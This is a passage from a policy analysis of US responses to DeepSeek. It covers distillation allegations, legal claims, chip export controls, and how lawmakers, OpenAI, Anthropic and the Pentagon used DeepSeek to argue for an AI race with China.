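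The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the "true cost" of the data DeepSeek copied. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains that DeepSeek itself said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. But the copied answers may have cost DeepSeek very little. At $15 per million tokens of output, a usual list price for Anthropic's mid-sized models in 2025, 150,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $4,500. The larger cost is what American companies spent developing the models that produced those answers.

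### What DeepSeek says about its training data

DeepSeek has said that it trained V3-Base, the first stage of V3, only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but said it had not included the answers intentionally. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the statement.

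This explains why V3 might call itself ChatGPT. It does not address OpenAI's main charge, which concerns later stages of training, when a developer teaches a finished base model to reason and rewards its better answers. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's peer reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The journal published the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek does not appear to have given a detailed public reply to Anthropic.

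The records that OpenAI and Anthropic describe make it very likely that people at DeepSeek used American models in ways the developers forbid, and that they used some of the output to train DeepSeek's own models. It is far less clear how much DeepSeek gained. Mahmood, who supports strong action against distillation, thinks DeepSeek's original distillation probably involved a few accounts and a few thousand samples. If that is right, copying may have given R1 a useful start, but most of its ability would have come from the training on checkable problems that DeepSeek described in its paper.

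Mahmood also argues that copying would explain why Chinese models consistently trail American ones by about seven months, since independent work would be unlikely to produce such a regular gap. But a company that reads American research and has fewer chips would also tend to trail by a steady amount. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

### Breach of contract, copyright and trade secrets

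The committee called DeepSeek's distillation "unlawful" in the summary of its 2025 report, but titled the section presenting the evidence "Potential Unauthorized Distillation". "Unauthorized" fits the evidence better. Lichtenberg (2026) describes a long global debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins, and people in that debate conflate at least four different legal claims.

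**Breach of contract** is the easiest claim to establish. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models or to extract data with automated tools. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. But breaking such terms is a private wrong, and the usual remedies are closing the account and suing. Someone who trains a model on answers that someone else posted online may never have agreed to the terms.

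Copyright gives the American companies limited help. US copyright protects what a human author has written, and a chatbot's answer probably does not qualify. Under its terms, OpenAI also assigns any rights it has in an answer to the user who asked for it. Copyright does not cover a skill, such as solving equations, however much it cost to develop.

A **trade secret** must be secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to protect it. An answer that any customer can buy is not secret. The reasoning that some models write before answering is a better candidate, because OpenAI hid its full text from users. Federal law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product, but not to obtain it by misrepresentation, so a court would probably look closely at the false accounts.

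Those accounts might also support a charge of fraud or unauthorized computer access. These are the most plausible criminal charges, but no prosecutor appears to have charged DeepSeek or its staff.

Mahmood's testimony cites the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who took more than two thousand pages of internal documents. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets, after a trial in which the defense could contest the evidence. DeepSeek has had no such trial, and its accusers say it questioned a product rather than took a company's files.

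Congress may clarify the law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which would create a government process to deter such copying, according to the House Select Committee on China. The government could also act under existing powers. Just Security recommends escalating gradually, with measures that include the Commerce Department's Entity List and financial sanctions. Neither requires a court to find that DeepSeek broke the law.

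Those measures, along with closing accounts, are appropriate responses to copying, but a device ban is not, because keeping DeepSeek off an official's phone does not stop the company's engineers from querying Claude. Anthropic links copying to safety by arguing that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. But an agency can test a model's safeguards directly, as CAISI has done with DeepSeek's, without knowing where the model's capabilities came from.

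### Where the figure of 60,000 chips came from

The committee's figure of at least 60,000 Nvidia chips is an outside estimate by SemiAnalysis. The committee described the chips in its breakdown by type as ones to which DeepSeek likely had "current access", which could include chips rented from someone else.

| Chip | Estimated number | Whether Nvidia could sell it to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until the controls of 2022 |
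| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025; sales later resumed under license |
| H100 | 10,000 | No, not without a license since 2022 |

On these figures, five-sixths of the chips are types that DeepSeek or High-Flyer could have bought legally at some point. The committee complained that Nvidia had designed chips to be as powerful as possible while "skirting" the controls. Claims Journal describes one of them, the H20, as tailored to comply with earlier American restrictions. A chip that stays within the limits is legal, though the committee's complaint may be a good argument for tightening them.

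If DeepSeek has the 10,000 H100s, they are the main problem. Someone may have smuggled them into China, or DeepSeek may have used them in a data center abroad. Export controls have mostly covered where a chip goes and who receives it, and Congress has still not passed the bills on remote access the committee wants.

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. That is about eight weeks on less than 4 percent of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate. Both figures can be right, because a company also needs chips to run experiments and answer its users. According to the published account, V3's training used no chip that was illegal to sell to China when Nvidia introduced it.

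### Investigations, prosecutions and Nvidia's reply

Singapore police raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people in early 2025 in the fraud case that the committee presented as chip smuggling to DeepSeek. The Commerce Department was also investigating whether DeepSeek had illegally imported chips through Singapore. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a public finding against the company.

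The anonymous State Department official who accused DeepSeek in June 2025 of helping China's military also told Reuters that the company had large numbers of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had a strong interest in that answer, and although it knew more than most about what it had sold, it would know much less about chips that a buyer had secretly resold.

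Chip smuggling to China certainly happens. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced a $2.5 billion case that would be the largest export control violation in American history, according to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026). The case makes it more believable that a Chinese AI company could get banned chips, but nothing public appears to show that the chips in this case went to DeepSeek.

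The documents Nvidia gave the committee do not fill this gap, because they concern its engineers' help with the H800. Helping a customer use a legally sold chip efficiently may undermine the purpose of an export control, but it does not violate the control. Nvidia said it worked with DeepSeek to promote the wider market for its technology and improve its products, according to Moolenaar's letter to the Commerce Secretary.

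The most serious allegation, made in February 2026, is that DeepSeek uses banned Blackwell chips. The unnamed administration official who told Reuters this may well have had intelligence to support it, but outsiders have only the official's word.

In its April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China dropped its earlier qualifications and wrote that its 2025 investigation had "revealed" that companies such as DeepSeek benefited from copying American models and from restricted chips.

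### Chip sales that the United States now allows

US policy on chip exports changed several times while these accusations were circulating. In April 2025, the government began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which Nvidia expected to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Tech Policy Press. By that summer, the administration had agreed to let sales resume. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule for case-by-case licenses.

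The United States is willing to license the H200, which is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. It is a better chip than the 10,000 H100s that DeepSeek supposedly should not have. That makes it harder to argue that a Chinese company's possession of H100s is a grave danger in itself, though the government can still punish any smuggling that took place before it relaxed the rule.

The January rule requires exporters to certify that the chips will not be used for military purposes, and it bars buyers from letting China's armed forces or security services use them, even remotely. Moolenaar, citing DeepSeek, wants the department to enforce the rule strictly, even if that effectively ends H200 sales to China.

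Legal chip sales may now matter more than smuggling. The House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) found that China "lawfully procures large volumes of advanced AI chips" and smuggles others. The committee's leaders are convinced that China is stealing American models, but according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*, witnesses at the hearing on that report concentrated on "more obvious problems". One witness recommended a bill that would require the government to notify Congress before approving such exports.

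The public evidence that DeepSeek evaded chip controls is weaker than the evidence that it copied American models. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least described the accounts they traced, while the chip evidence consists of an outside estimate, statements from two anonymous officials, and inquiries with no announced result. This justifies investigating DeepSeek's suppliers and checking where Nvidia's chips end up. Proof of evasion would justify prosecuting the smugglers and putting DeepSeek on the Entity List, but it would not make the app less safe for officials to use, because the same weights give the same answers on any chip.

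## How lawmakers and companies used DeepSeek to argue for an AI race

People who present AI as a race with China usually combine three claims:

1. China is close behind the United States.
2. Losing the lead would be dangerous.
3. The United States should move faster or regulate AI less.

A person can hold any of these views without the others. For example, someone may think that China is close behind and still want stricter safety tests. DeepSeek's R1 is direct evidence only of how close China is, not of what would happen if China took the lead or whether regulation was slowing American companies down.

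### Three months or eighteen

*DeepSeek Unmasked*, the 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, opens by quoting a "U.S. AI Executive" who dismisses industry claims of an 18-month American lead and says "it's closer to three months". The committee does not name the executive, so readers cannot tell whether the executive worked for a company that stood to gain from the committee's recommendations. The committee also does not explain how the executive arrived at the three-month figure or mention it again in the body of the report.

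HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* gave the remark more authority than it had by presenting it as the committee report's "key assessment". Huot-Marchand correctly attributed it to an unnamed executive.

Published estimates put the gap at more than three months but much less than eighteen. In written answers to the committee in September 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic said the company's tests showed that R1 "temporarily narrowed" the American lead from 18 months to 6 (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). R1-0528, the May 2025 update, was also about six months behind in most areas. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, a figure Mahmood (2026) cited to the committee. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in 2026.

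These estimates depend on which abilities the testers measure. Anthropic found that R1 was competitive with American models in mathematics but lagged in general knowledge and science, so an executive thinking mainly of mathematics could honestly have put the gap at three months. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable American models in 2024 and 15 Chinese ones, according to The Washington Times (2025), but those counts don't measure how many months apart the best models are.

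The claim that China is close behind is therefore reasonably well supported even without the anonymous executive. Six to eight months is a short lead, and the committee could have made its point with a figure that readers could check.

### What the committee's leaders wanted

Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, gave the strongest warning about losing the AI race when he opened the hearing on June 25, 2025. He said the United States was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its center, and that whoever leads in AI may well determine "the future balance of power", according to Newsday. But the bill he was promoting that day, the No Adversarial AI Act, concerns which AI models federal agencies use. It would not speed up American AI labs or repeal any AI rules.

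In a press release about the bill, Moolenaar said that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn't innovate – it steals, scales, and subverts", MeriTalk reported. Two months earlier, his committee had warned that China "remains capable of rapidly innovating". The best policy response depends on which claim is right. If China advances mainly by copying American models, faster American progress gives it better models to copy, and protecting those models would help more than building them sooner.

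Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, made a case for the bill that doesn't depend on an AI race and would apply equally if Chinese models were ten years behind. He argued that AI controlled by hostile governments should not run on federal devices or handle federal data, according to The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI*.

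The two leaders also used DeepSeek to argue for slowing China down, as in their January 2025 letter on chip controls, announced in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips* (2025). In May they asked the Commerce Department to give its AI Safety Institute, soon renamed CAISI, a larger role in "understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress, according to the committee's *Select Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025). They wanted more government testing of AI while others were citing China as a reason for less government involvement.

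Moolenaar came closest to arguing for speed in *The US Must Win the AI Race*, a policy framework from the House Select Committee on the CCP that calls for "unleashing American innovators". Yet several of its proposals would impose new restrictions. Companies would have to train all frontier models inside the United States, even if they could get electricity sooner abroad, and keep Chinese chips out of advanced AI data centers. Countries that benefit from American AI would have to refuse military agreements with China.

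Lawmakers were still using DeepSeek as an example a year later. In March 2026, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing with the company's name in the title, where Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, spoke of maintaining American leadership in technology (Walkinshaw 2026, in *DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics*). Quaggin reported in the South China Morning Post that speakers at the Select Committee's hearing that April warned that American immigration and research policies could be holding back innovation. People who want the United States to move faster may therefore want more foreign scientists or research money, without objecting to AI regulation.

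### OpenAI's submission to the White House

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI replied on March 13 with a 15-page submission from Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs. Lehane (2025) wrote that DeepSeek "shows that our lead is not wide and is narrowing", that the plan should ensure American AI prevails over AI led by the Chinese Communist Party, and that American developers needed "the freedom to innovate".

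Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". The submission offers no evidence that the state runs the company. Its main argument is that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand, and that the Communist Party could compel it to alter its models. Those are good reasons for caution, but they apply to private companies in China too. Homeland Security later described DeepSeek as privately owned.

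OpenAI wanted relief from state regulation. Lehane counted 781 AI bills that state legislators proposed that year and warned that they would help China, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and security would get protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state law this way.

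DeepSeek is weak evidence for this proposal. The bills had not become law, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, Lehane's example of a frontier-model rule, in September 2024, so state laws of that kind could not have narrowed the lead that OpenAI was worried about losing. They might slow American companies in the future, but Lehane did not estimate by how much. The argument about uneven enforcement is better, though it applies to most American regulation of products that compete with foreign ones.

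OpenAI also used DeepSeek to argue that the government should protect its ability to train models on copyrighted works under *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some uses without the owner's permission. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited access to data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". This seems overstated, since American companies could pay for licenses and have other advantages, such as better chips.

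The submission suggests that data centers in friendly countries might have to avoid Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks", as one of several possible conditions for receiving American technology. It also proposes that the government test foreign models for backdoors. It does not ask for a general ban on Chinese models.

### Anthropic's submission

Anthropic had sent its own submission a week earlier. It also wrote of American "dominance" and expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027 (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that the United States needed to stay ahead, but drew a different lesson from DeepSeek.

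Anthropic's submission used DeepSeek only to argue for government testing. Anthropic judged that R1 did not itself have dangerous capabilities relevant to national security, but R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the wording was clearly malicious. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test such models quickly, whether foreign or American. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and give testers access to classified computing systems. Anthropic also wrote that if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers like itself to test for them.

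In its submission, Anthropic proposed 50 gigawatts of new electricity for the AI industry by 2027 and quicker permits for power and data centers. It also favored more oversight of models and did not ask for relief from state AI rules.

Anthropic also asked for tighter export controls, including on Nvidia's H20 chip, but did not name DeepSeek in that part of the submission. Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were due to press for stronger controls in meetings with the Select Committee and other committees that month, according to Axios (2025).

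By September, Clark was using DeepSeek to argue directly for export controls. In his answers to the committee, he noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described a fourfold disadvantage in computing. DeepSeek had also reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on Chinese-made Huawei chips. Clark took this as evidence that the controls were working and urged the government not to license the H20 for sale to China.

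This argument risks becoming impossible to disprove, because a small gap between American and Chinese models can be taken as a reason to tighten the export controls, and a large gap as evidence that they work. Measuring their effect would require knowing how much better DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips, which nobody can observe. Liang's complaint is probably the best evidence that the controls slowed DeepSeek down, because he had no reason to make American policy look effective, although he might have wanted an excuse for trailing.

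Clark also presented new safety test results in which R1-0528 refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic was testing a competitor, and its own models still answered about half the questions. The difference is large even so, and it supports testing models before release more than developing them faster.

### The AI Action Plan

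The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote it, according to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reprinted long excerpts in *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments by its researchers.

The plan opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and it compares this race to the space race. It warns that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. OpenAI based its case on a shrinking American lead, whereas the White House described the United States as the current world leader in data center construction, computing hardware and models.

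The plan's main remedy is deregulation. It tells agencies to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI-related funding. Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) concluded that the plan lets industry move as fast as it wants "in the name of global competition". This fairly describes the innovation section, but the plan also calls for stronger enforcement of chip controls and more government testing.

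CAISI received two tasks concerning Chinese models:

- It should test leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results when appropriate.
- It should look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI used in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy. This includes comparing American and foreign models' abilities and tracking how widely Americans use the foreign ones.

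These tasks can produce evidence for or against the race framing, since CAISI might find that a Chinese model is safe or far behind. The plan ordered CAISI to test American models for national security risks, but it ordered political bias checks only for Chinese models.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS pointed out that the United States wants allies to build on American technology, but the AI Action Plan's talk of "dominance" may make them more anxious about depending on that technology. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the plan but still called for strict export controls and transparency rules.

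### People who disagreed

President Trump was more relaxed about DeepSeek than many members of Congress. On January 27, 2025, as Nvidia's shares fell, he called DeepSeek's model a "wake-up call" for American companies to focus on "competing to win". In the same speech, he said it "could be very much a positive development" because it might make AI cheaper, according to The Hill's *Trump*. The Daily Wire's *Should Be A Wake-Up Call* also quotes him praising his decision to revoke President Biden's AI rules.

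A reporter asked Trump on February 7 whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. "No," he answered, and called cheaper AI "a very good development, not a bad development" (Trump (2025), in *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan*). House members introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act the same day. Trump wanted American companies to win the AI race with fewer rules, but he disagreed that a cheap Chinese model was bad news. He had a point about cost, because American companies could study and use DeepSeek's published methods. However, he did not address what happens to an official's prompts on a Chinese server.

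Opponents of chip controls welcomed his answer. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that the controls were already backfiring by making Chinese companies more competitive. According to Huot-Marchand, Julia Stoyanovich of New York University told a House science panel that a cold war over AI benefits nobody, because "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better".

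DeepSeek's low reported training cost fits this view, but Liang's complaint about chips counts against it. A chip shortage can force engineers to become more efficient and still leave them worse off than if they had the chips. The stronger objection to a cold war concerns China's aims. Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers are not pursuing artificial general intelligence, which suggests that the two countries may not be racing toward the same thing.

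Advocates of open models mostly accepted the competition with China but argued that American companies should compete by publishing more open models, because DeepSeek had shown how quickly a free model can spread. Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that Chinese open-weight models were more capable and more widely used than American ones, and that correcting this should be the priority. The Action Plan likewise says open models have "geostrategic value", though it leaves each developer to decide whether to release one.

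Releasing open weights conflicts with other proposals that people justified by the same competition. Anthropic wanted export restrictions on certain model weights, and Moolenaar's framework would keep frontier weights under American jurisdiction, which a company cannot do if it releases them openly. OpenAI declined to pick between open and closed models, calling it a "false choice".

### Who gains from each position

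| Remedy | Who urged it | Who would gain commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer state AI rules | OpenAI; the Action Plan | American developers, through lower costs and less liability |
| Training on copyrighted works | OpenAI | American developers, at the expense of authors and publishers |
| Tighter chip controls | The committee's leaders; Anthropic | American developers that compete with Chinese ones |
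| Looser chip controls | Internet Governance Project | Nvidia and other chip sellers |
| More government testing | The committee's leaders; Anthropic | Developers that already test their models thoroughly |
| Keeping Chinese models out of agencies | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | American companies that sell AI to the government |
| More American open models | Withers; the Action Plan | Companies that host free models or build products on them |

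OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the government to buy AI faster, which would bring them more business regardless of what happened in China. OpenAI has an especially direct interest in its legal proposals because it would face the state laws and copyright claims itself. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI's submission invoked China often and implied that China would take the lead if OpenAI did not get what it asked for.

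Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had been lobbying for before DeepSeek was widely known. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so it had an interest in keeping open models free of restrictions. OpenAI's submission supports Platformer's point, since Lehane wrote that its proposals came from or updated the company's *Economic Blueprint*, which OpenAI had first published a week before R1's release.

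## Whether the bans and the investigation strengthened the race argument

OpenAI, Meta and several members of Congress used DeepSeek to argue for policies they already wanted. The government may have made those arguments more persuasive by treating the company as a security threat, since people tend to trust a warning from Homeland Security more than one from DeepSeek's competitors. If so, the bans, which were meant to keep the app off officials' phones, also helped persuade Washington to develop AI faster and with fewer safeguards.

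### Securitization and the causal argument

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of *securitization* in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. In their account, someone with authority declares that a danger, real or not, threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state, and that the normal rules are too slow to deal with it. Securitization succeeds only if the audience agrees. The government can then take exceptional measures that people would otherwise resist, such as acting in secret or suspending a legal safeguard.

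Applied to DeepSeek, the argument has four premises:

1. The bans and the investigation made DeepSeek a national security matter.
2. Officials carried that judgment into policy on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.
3. That policy put speed ahead of caution.
4. Without the bans and the investigation, it would not have done so, or not to the same degree.

The race argument depends on all four claims. Someone can believe both that DeepSeek is a security risk and that Washington is moving too fast, but doubt that one led to the other.

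### Whether the bans made DeepSeek a security matter

The House Select Committee on China attempted securitization when it called DeepSeek a tool for spying and stealing. But most of the measures that followed were ordinary. Agencies used the kind of IT policy that the House has used against WhatsApp, and Homeland Security used a purchasing law that the government had already applied to a Swiss company. The most exceptional proposal, Senator Hawley's bill, never left committee. President Trump himself said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was not a national security threat.

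Other governments restricted DeepSeek at about the same time. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked it on government computers in February 2025 because they were worried about data collection and leaks, The Korea Times reported. Italy, Taiwan and Australia also imposed restrictions early that year, Italy for privacy and the other two for security. These governments could justify their restrictions without citing a contest for AI leadership.

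The comparison shows that a government can ban DeepSeek without accepting the race framing. It is weaker evidence of how a ban affects American politics, because none of these countries was competing with China to build the most capable models.

US news coverage sometimes linked the bans to a race with China even when the government did not. Homeland Security's published reasons for its 2026 order concern data, app flaws and possible malware, but ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) described the dispute as "highlighting tensions in the tech race between the two countries".

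### How officials used the committee's report

If the investigation had shaped frontier AI policy, later policy documents would likely cite it. Several cite *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee's 2025 report. Homeland Security listed it among the sources for the removal order, and Representative John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, relied on it in letters to the Commerce Department about chip sales. The committee also built on it in its April 2026 report on smuggling and distillation. All of these documents concern keeping Chinese products out of the United States or American technology out of China. No document that loosens the rules for American developers appears to cite the report.

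Moolenaar's statement on the removal order used race framing when it referred to the chips "that keep America ahead of the CCP", but it also called the order a "commonsense AI guardrail", according to the Select Committee on the CCP. A ban limits how the government uses AI, so it could make lawmakers more comfortable with the idea that officials should examine a model before they rely on it, which would help the case for caution.

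The committee's later inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models is better evidence that security investigations strengthened the race argument, because the resulting report called for the US to compete harder with an American open-weight alternative. But the government could support such a model and still require thorough safety tests.

OpenAI sent the White House its submission on DeepSeek and the AI race five weeks before the committee published its report, so the report cannot have prompted the submission. On May 22, 2025, five weeks after the report, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how supporters of the moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose an AI arms race to China. No public evidence appears to connect the vote to the committee's findings, and the moratorium did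 not become law.

### Speed and caution in the fiscal 2026 defense act

The defense act of December 2025 contains Congress's two DeepSeek bans and also directs the military to adopt AI faster. The act also contains a good deal of caution, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, so the combination doesn't necessarily mean that Congress saw the bans and the faster adoption as parts of one race.

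| Section | What it does | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 218 | Creates an alternative testing route for new software purchases, to "enhance agility" | Speed |
| 902 | Tells the Pentagon's chief technology officer to help move research into use quickly | Speed |
| 1061 | Makes the Pentagon tell Congress when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons | Caution |
| 1513 | Orders security standards for AI, which will become contract requirements | Caution |
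| 1533 | Orders a framework for assessing all major AI systems, including tests and ethical principles | Caution |
| 1535 | Sets up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI | Both |
| 6603 | Orders risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI in intelligence work | Caution |

Congress did not make the cautious sections very strong. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, calls the framework for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with guidance that the Biden White House issued in 2024. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to explain its waivers but does not limit them. Toh sees "contradictory impulses" in the act, because Congress tries to reduce the risks of AI while pushing agencies to depend on it sooner. Even so, the new tests suggest that Congress did not put speed above everything else.

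Appearing in the same statute also means little, because the statute is the annual defense bill, which contains most AI legislation and this time runs to 1,259 pages. The DeepSeek bans were fairly minor even among the sections on China. Kraus thinks the most significant section may be the one that sets new limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips.

Section 1535 is the part of frontier AI policy that the investigation is most likely to have influenced. It requires the new committee to forecast AI development, assess adversaries' progress, write policies to reduce risks and plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Select Committee had asked for much the same in its 2025 recommendations on strategic surprise. No public evidence seems to show that the drafters took the idea from those recommendations. If they did, the investigation helped create a body that must consider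 the dangers of advanced AI as well as China.

### The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

On January 9, three weeks after the defense act became law, the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), issued a six-page AI strategy. In it, the department tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment normally means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, so the department is accepting some risk that military AI won't do what they intend.

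The strategy turns this principle into specific orders:

- The military should have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release.
- Officials should treat delays in testing, certification and contracting as "blockers" to eliminate.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Leaders should weigh risks "as if we were at war".

This fits the theory of securitization better than any DeepSeek ban does, because the department describes an emergency and uses it to justify setting aside normal rules.

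But the strategy mentions neither DeepSeek nor China, only "adversaries" and "the enemy". It attributes the race to the pace of commercial innovation in America's private sector. It cites President Trump's executive order of January 23, 2025, and his AI Action Plan as its authority. It does not mention the Select Committee or the ban on DeepSeek that Congress had just imposed on the department.

The department presumably had China in mind as the main adversary. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* calls the memo partly a response to China's rapid military buildup. The strategy also has a classified annex, which may name China or even DeepSeek. But China's military buildup would explain such a response even without DeepSeek's chatbot. The Pentagon had also been trying to speed up before R1, since this was its third AI acceleration strategy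 in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

Several of the obstacles the department wants to remove are American. Under the strategy, contracting officials must demand that AI companies allow "any lawful use" of their models, which would override the companies' restrictions. A memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026 also requires national security agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A dispute with American suppliers explains that rule more directly than anything DeepSeek did.

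The third premise therefore holds for the Pentagon and much of the White House's policy, but only partly for Congress. Congress and the executive branch may also clash. Kraus warns that the Pentagon might carry out the assessment framework in section 1533 with less concern for safety than the text suggests.

### Race framing before DeepSeek

American officials had been talking about an AI race for years before R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing such a race back to 2017, when China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

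In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. Two years later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

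Opponents of AI regulation had already used the race framing. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI".

The events of January 2025 are especially hard to reconcile with the causal argument. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, the day DeepSeek released R1. On January 23 he issued his own order, which made "global AI dominance" national policy and which the Pentagon later cited for its strategy. That order came before every ban, since the Navy sent the first known federal warning against DeepSeek on January 24.

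R1 gave officials a new argument for decisions they had already made. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order. R1 also made the rhetoric more heated. *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) reports that in February 2025, two months before the Select Committee's report, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a defense software company, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China".

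It is more plausible that fear of China made DeepSeek easier to ban than that the bans strengthened the race argument. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, the bans may have added little to a fear that already existed.

The administration's chip policy does not fit the causal argument well either. The administration approved sales of Nvidia's chips to China, which someone who wanted to slow China down would not have done. But David Sacks defines winning as having the world run on American technology, and by that definition selling chips to China can count as racing. The race framing can support opposite policies, so it is hard to say what the bans would have pushed officials to do.

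### Research on race narratives

Transformer's article draws on a 2026 paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. To trace how the technology industry has used the race argument, they examined companies' public statements, lobbying campaigns and links to officials, and found that companies had invoked China in support of chip controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. They also compared the American account of the race with Chinese policy documents. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and in its latest five-year plan China says only that it will "explore development paths" toward AGI.

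This method can show who used the argument and who stood to gain, but not that officials would have decided differently without the argument, because a company may lobby for something the government already intends to do. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, although they spend far less than American ones. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of the organizations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

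*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a broader version of this criticism, which holds that the race began as "a fiction" promoted almost entirely in the West and that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. The Pentagon's remark about the US private sector fits this view fairly well.

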